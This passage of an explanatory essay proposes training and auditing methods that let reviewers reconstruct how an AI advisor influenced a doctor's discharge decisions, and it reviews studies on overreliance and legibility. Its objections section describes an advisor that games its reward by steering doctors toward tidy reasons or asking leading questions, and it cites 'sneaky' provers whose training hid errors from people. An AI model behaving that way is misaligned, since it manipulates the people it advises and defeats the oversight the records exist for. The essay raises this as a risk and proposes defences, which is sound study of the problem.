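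Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that early rounds of a conversation influence the result, but that errors are hard to trace back to them. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who did three tasks, including planning a trip, with a chatbot that gave some plausible false information. People who relied on it too much tended to skip the instructions and copy whole passages. Some hesitated, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the false information. A sceptical question in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that a doctor examined the advice. These patterns are differences between groups, and the study does not show that an auditor could use them to detect overreliance in a single conversation.

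Before narrowing the discussion, a trained chatbot could ask what the doctor wants to decide and which considerations seem important. It could mark each consideration it introduced, so the final list contains "focus on oxygen" as well as "discharge today". This would be hard for fixed software, which would have to recognise which remarks mattered.

A simpler alternative is to have a second model read the transcript afterwards and list what the chatbot introduced. This would require no change to the chatbot, but it would come too late to record the doctor's first view. Adding a short form at the start might achieve most of what the training is meant to achieve, and any trial of the proposal should include this combination as a comparison.

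### A possible training objective

A training objective is the score that a model learns to raise. The following one is an illustration:

reward = Q + λA

Q is the quality of the final decision, from 0 to 1. A measures how well an auditor can predict, from the record, what the person would have decided without advice. The weight λ determines how much A counts. For a discharge, A could be:

A = 1 − (p − d)²

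Here p is the auditor's probability that the doctor, without advice, would have discharged the patient, and d is 1 if the doctor would have done so and 0 if not.

Suppose decisions made with an ordinary advisor have an average quality Q of 0.90, but the auditor can only guess 50% for every doctor, so A is 0.75. A second advisor asks more questions, which slightly distracts doctors and lowers Q to 0.88. But its records let the auditor assign a 90% probability of discharge to doctors who would have discharged the patient and 10% to those who would not, so A is 0.99. With λ at 0.2, the second advisor scores higher (1.078 against 1.05). With λ at 0.05, it scores lower (about 0.930 against 0.938). The two score the same when λ is about 0.08. Whoever sets λ decides how many worse decisions are acceptable in exchange for better records. A hospital that would accept none should instead require that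 Q does not fall, and raise A within that limit.

The difficult part is finding d. Researchers could have doctors decide the same cases with and without advice, several weeks apart, as one of the radiology experiments did. They could also simulate doctors with a language model, which is much cheaper but only works as well as the model resembles real doctors. They should not use the first view in the record as d, because the auditor could copy it and score perfectly, and the advisor could learn to ask for first views in a way that made the answers predictable.

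Common outcomes also let an auditor score well without reading the record of the consultation. If doctors would send 95% of such patients home anyway, an auditor who always answers 95% gets an average A of 0.95. The objective should therefore reward only the improvement over an auditor who has the patient's file but not that record.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes the nearest existing training method, which uses a similar comparison. The method rewards a model for written reasoning that lets a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. In some tests, the original question includes a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and the second model predicts the first model's answer when the cue is removed. Training raised the accuracy of these predictions by 35 points, but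 the gains did not extend to cues against an answer. With more varied changes to the question, training raised accuracy by only 2 points.

Their method predicts what a model would do, whereas the proposal requires predicting what a person would do, and much of a person's thinking is never recorded. The drop from 35 points to 2 is also discouraging. In the tests with cues, the researchers knew which influence to look for, but in an ordinary consultation almost anything a chatbot writes might influence the doctor.

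The closest precedent for the quality term is *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), by Band, Li and colleagues. They trained a language model to write text that helps readers make accurate forecasts, for example about a patient's diagnosis. In both human and automated evaluations, it was much better calibrated than models of similar accuracy. Band and colleagues considered rewarding the quality of readers' decisions directly but chose forecasts, partly because it is hard to trace how what readers learned from a text affected their decisions, a problem the proposal would have to solve.

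### Withholding advice at random

A hospital can check its records by sometimes withholding the advice. Suppose it does so in a random 5% of 4,000 suitable cases a year, or 200 cases. Doctors discharge 62% of patients when they see the advice and 50% when they don't. Advice then raises the discharge rate by 12 percentage points, plus or minus about seven. If the auditor's reconstructions imply that doctors would have discharged 61% without advice, the reconstructions are probably wrong on average.

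Withholding advice can also test how well a doctor's first view reflects their unaided judgment. Doctors would record a first view in every case before learning whether they would get advice. If their final decision matched their first view in 190 of the 200 cases without advice, the first view would be a good stand-in. If it matched in only 150, doctors would be recording careless first views or often changing their minds without advice, and an auditor should not attribute every later change to the AI.

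But the method can't verify the reconstruction of an individual decision. An auditor who gives every patient a 50% chance of discharge without advice would match the hospital's average, and so would one who gives half the patients a 100% chance and the rest 0%. The 12 points are also a net figure. Advice might have changed 12 decisions in 100 from keeping the patient to discharging them, or 20 in that direction and 8 in the other.

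Withholding today's advice also does not undo the influence of earlier advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments when this influence is present.

An online experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) shows the value of a comparison group without AI advice, and how dropouts can distort the comparison. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults faced decisions designed to expose common biases. In one, they imagined being a taxi driver who had just made a passenger miss a flight by taking the route that was usually more reliable. The bad outcome raised the share who switched to the less reliable route by 32 percentage points among people without AI, and by 10 points among those who had to consult a chatbot that gave direct advice. But 94% of the people without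 AI finished the experiment, compared with 70% of those who had to use this chatbot. The people who stayed may have differed from those who left, so the chatbot may not have caused the whole gap. A hospital would face the same problem if it left out consultations that busy doctors abandoned.

Withholding advice would be unethical where good evidence shows that the advice prevents serious harm, as a warning about a dangerous drug combination might. It would also be wrong in an emergency, or where doctors have stopped making a check themselves because the system does it. It is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the advice helps and a mistake would be easy to correct. Even then, patients and staff should know that the hospital withholds advice.

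Delaying the advice is often safer than withholding it. The doctor would record a final decision, and the software would then reveal the advice before anybody acted. The hospital would get a decision made without advice, and the patient would still benefit from the advice. This works only if the doctor makes the first decision as if it will be carried out.

### What the nearest experiments found

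Training can make an AI's answers easier to check, though it often has drawbacks. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could verify. The larger model earned rewards for convincing the smaller one, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. As training continued, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

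The helpful solutions were correct 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kim and Lee avoided this loss by leaving the first model unchanged and training a second one to rewrite its solutions in checkable form. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, compared with 22.3% for their own version of the older method. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

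A hospital could likewise keep its diagnostic model and train a second one to set out the recommendation as claims. But the training would have much less feedback than it does in school mathematics, where the correct answers are known. After a patient is discharged, nobody may ever learn whether another night in hospital would have been better.

Splitting advice into parts has a more worrying result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications.

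| Separate verdicts | Measure | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreed | Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | Followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreed | Overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its parts agreed. Visible disagreement had almost no effect. In the discharge example, three claims in favour of going home might look like three independent opinions, even though one model wrote them all. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts only when they conflict. That might reduce overreliance, but a doctor can't report adopting a claim that the software never showed.

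Evidence attached to each claim might help, if people read it. In the fact-checking experiment that Sun describes, 64% of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, and only three of 208 opened none. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. So the evidence did not prevent overreliance, even though most participants opened all of it.

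An advisor could also give evidence without recommending anything. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposed this approach, but accepted that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested it with 302 people who judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. When the AI was wrong, 74% of the first group's answers matched its prediction, compared with 53% of the second group's. When the AI was right, 18% of the first group's answers and 24% of the second group's differed from its prediction. Both groups took about 18 minutes.

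The AI was wrong on half of the questions, which favours any method that makes people agree with it less. Going by these rates, showing only the evidence would do more good than harm if the AI were wrong at least about a quarter of the time, but not if it were wrong a tenth of the time. Showing only the evidence also makes reconstruction harder, because an auditor has no recommendation to compare the decision with, even though the evidence can still determine what people choose. On one question, the evidence pointed to the wrong price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose it.

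Chatbots that prompt reflection have had modest results. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues had 21 people choose investments with two assistants. One recommended funds. The other had participants write out their reasoning first, then added comments. The second assistant led to slightly better choices but took more effort and produced fewer new ideas, and participants were evenly split on which they preferred. Its records would be good for reconstructing decisions, because the person's original text remains visible beside the AI's additions.

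BIT also tested a chatbot that encouraged people to reflect and gave no direct answers. It made people's answers to two moral dilemmas more consistent. But it did not significantly reduce their tendency to stick with a bad choice because of money already spent, while the chatbot that gave direct advice did. If encouraging reflection makes a chatbot less useful, a hospital that used one would get a better account of the advice but less benefit from it.

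The system in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) comes closest to the whole proposal. Participants judging applicants to graduate school first rated how much each attribute, such as grades, should raise or lower an applicant's chances, and only then saw the AI's ratings. They could discuss any disagreement with a chatbot and revise their ratings. The paper reports that participants relied on the AI more appropriately with this system than when they got an ordinary recommendation and explanation.

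However, that AI also revised its ratings, moving further towards the person's when the person's argument was stronger and the AI was less certain. Suppose the AI rates an applicant's grades at +13 points and the participant rates them at −5. If the formula gives both views equal weight, the AI moves to +4. If the participant also settles on +4, a record of the final ratings alone shows perfect agreement and omits the 9 points that each side moved. The record therefore has to keep every version with its time. The study did not test whether an auditor could use such a record to work out what participants would have decided alone.

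### Objections

Doctors may not have time for the extra steps. In BIT's experiment, the median time was just under six minutes without AI and almost ten with the reflective chatbot, and only 65% of the people assigned to that chatbot finished. If the steps took 90 seconds per discharge, a doctor with 12 discharges a day would lose 18 minutes. A hospital could require the full record only when the doctor's first view differs from the advice, but this would reward agreement, as the Home Office's rule for IPIC does. Doctors could save time by guessing what the AI will recommend and recording that as their first view. Requiring the full record for a random sample of cases, plus those with the highest stakes, would avoid this problem.

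The record may also change the decision it is supposed to describe. Le and colleagues used a separate group to find out why people chose as they did, because having to explain a choice makes people think about it differently. A hospital might benefit if this made doctors more careful, but an auditor could not assume that doctors outside the sample decided the same way.

A more serious worry is that doctors who fear liability will write with a future lawsuit in mind, for example by entering "consider further observation" every time. Doctors would probably be more candid if the hospital reserved the records for research and safety reviews, but patients would then lose the explanation that the records could have given them. As a compromise, the hospital could give the patient a short account of what the advice changed and keep the detailed responses for reviewers. Whether a court would respect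 that arrangement depends on local law.

Privacy depends on how much the software collects. Liu and colleagues recorded mouse movements and three-second pauses, which a manager could misuse to monitor staff. The discharge record needs only a first view, the advice, three responses and a final decision. Even these would let a manager rank doctors by how often they change their minds, and doctors would soon learn to avoid changing them. The hospital could prevent this by reporting results by department and opening individual records only after a complaint. It would also have to keep the records long enough for patients to complain, which would increase the damage from a leak.

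The figures can seem more precise than they are. "85% confident that the sensor was loose" might be based on thousands of similar readings or on a dozen, and the advisor should indicate which. An auditor should be equally careful about dividing influence over a decision into shares. The discharge required both an explanation for the low reading and a nurse for the evening, so crediting the AI with 60% of it makes no sense. The record supports only the conclusion that the advice probably changed the decision, mainly through the claim about the sensor.

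The strongest objection is that training an advisor with rewards for convincing records may teach it to produce tidy ones. It could steer doctors towards simple reasons, or ask "You accepted the point about the sensor, didn't you?" to get a yes. The sneaky solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment show that training can make errors harder for people to see. Their method also suggests a defence, training the auditor on records from deliberately misleading advisors. A simpler precaution is to take some tasks away from the advisor. Fixed software should ask doctors, in neutral wording, for their first view and the claims they adopted, and the people who score the records should use unaided decisions that the advisor had no chance to influence.

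A randomised trial could then show whether training is worth the risk. Some doctors would use an ordinary chatbot, some would use the same chatbot and fill in a fixed form before and after, and some would use a chatbot trained for reconstruction. Several weeks later, all the doctors would decide the same cases without advice, and auditors who had seen only the records would try to predict those decisions. If the auditors did as well with the form as with the trained chatbot, hospitals could use the form with an ordinary chatbot.
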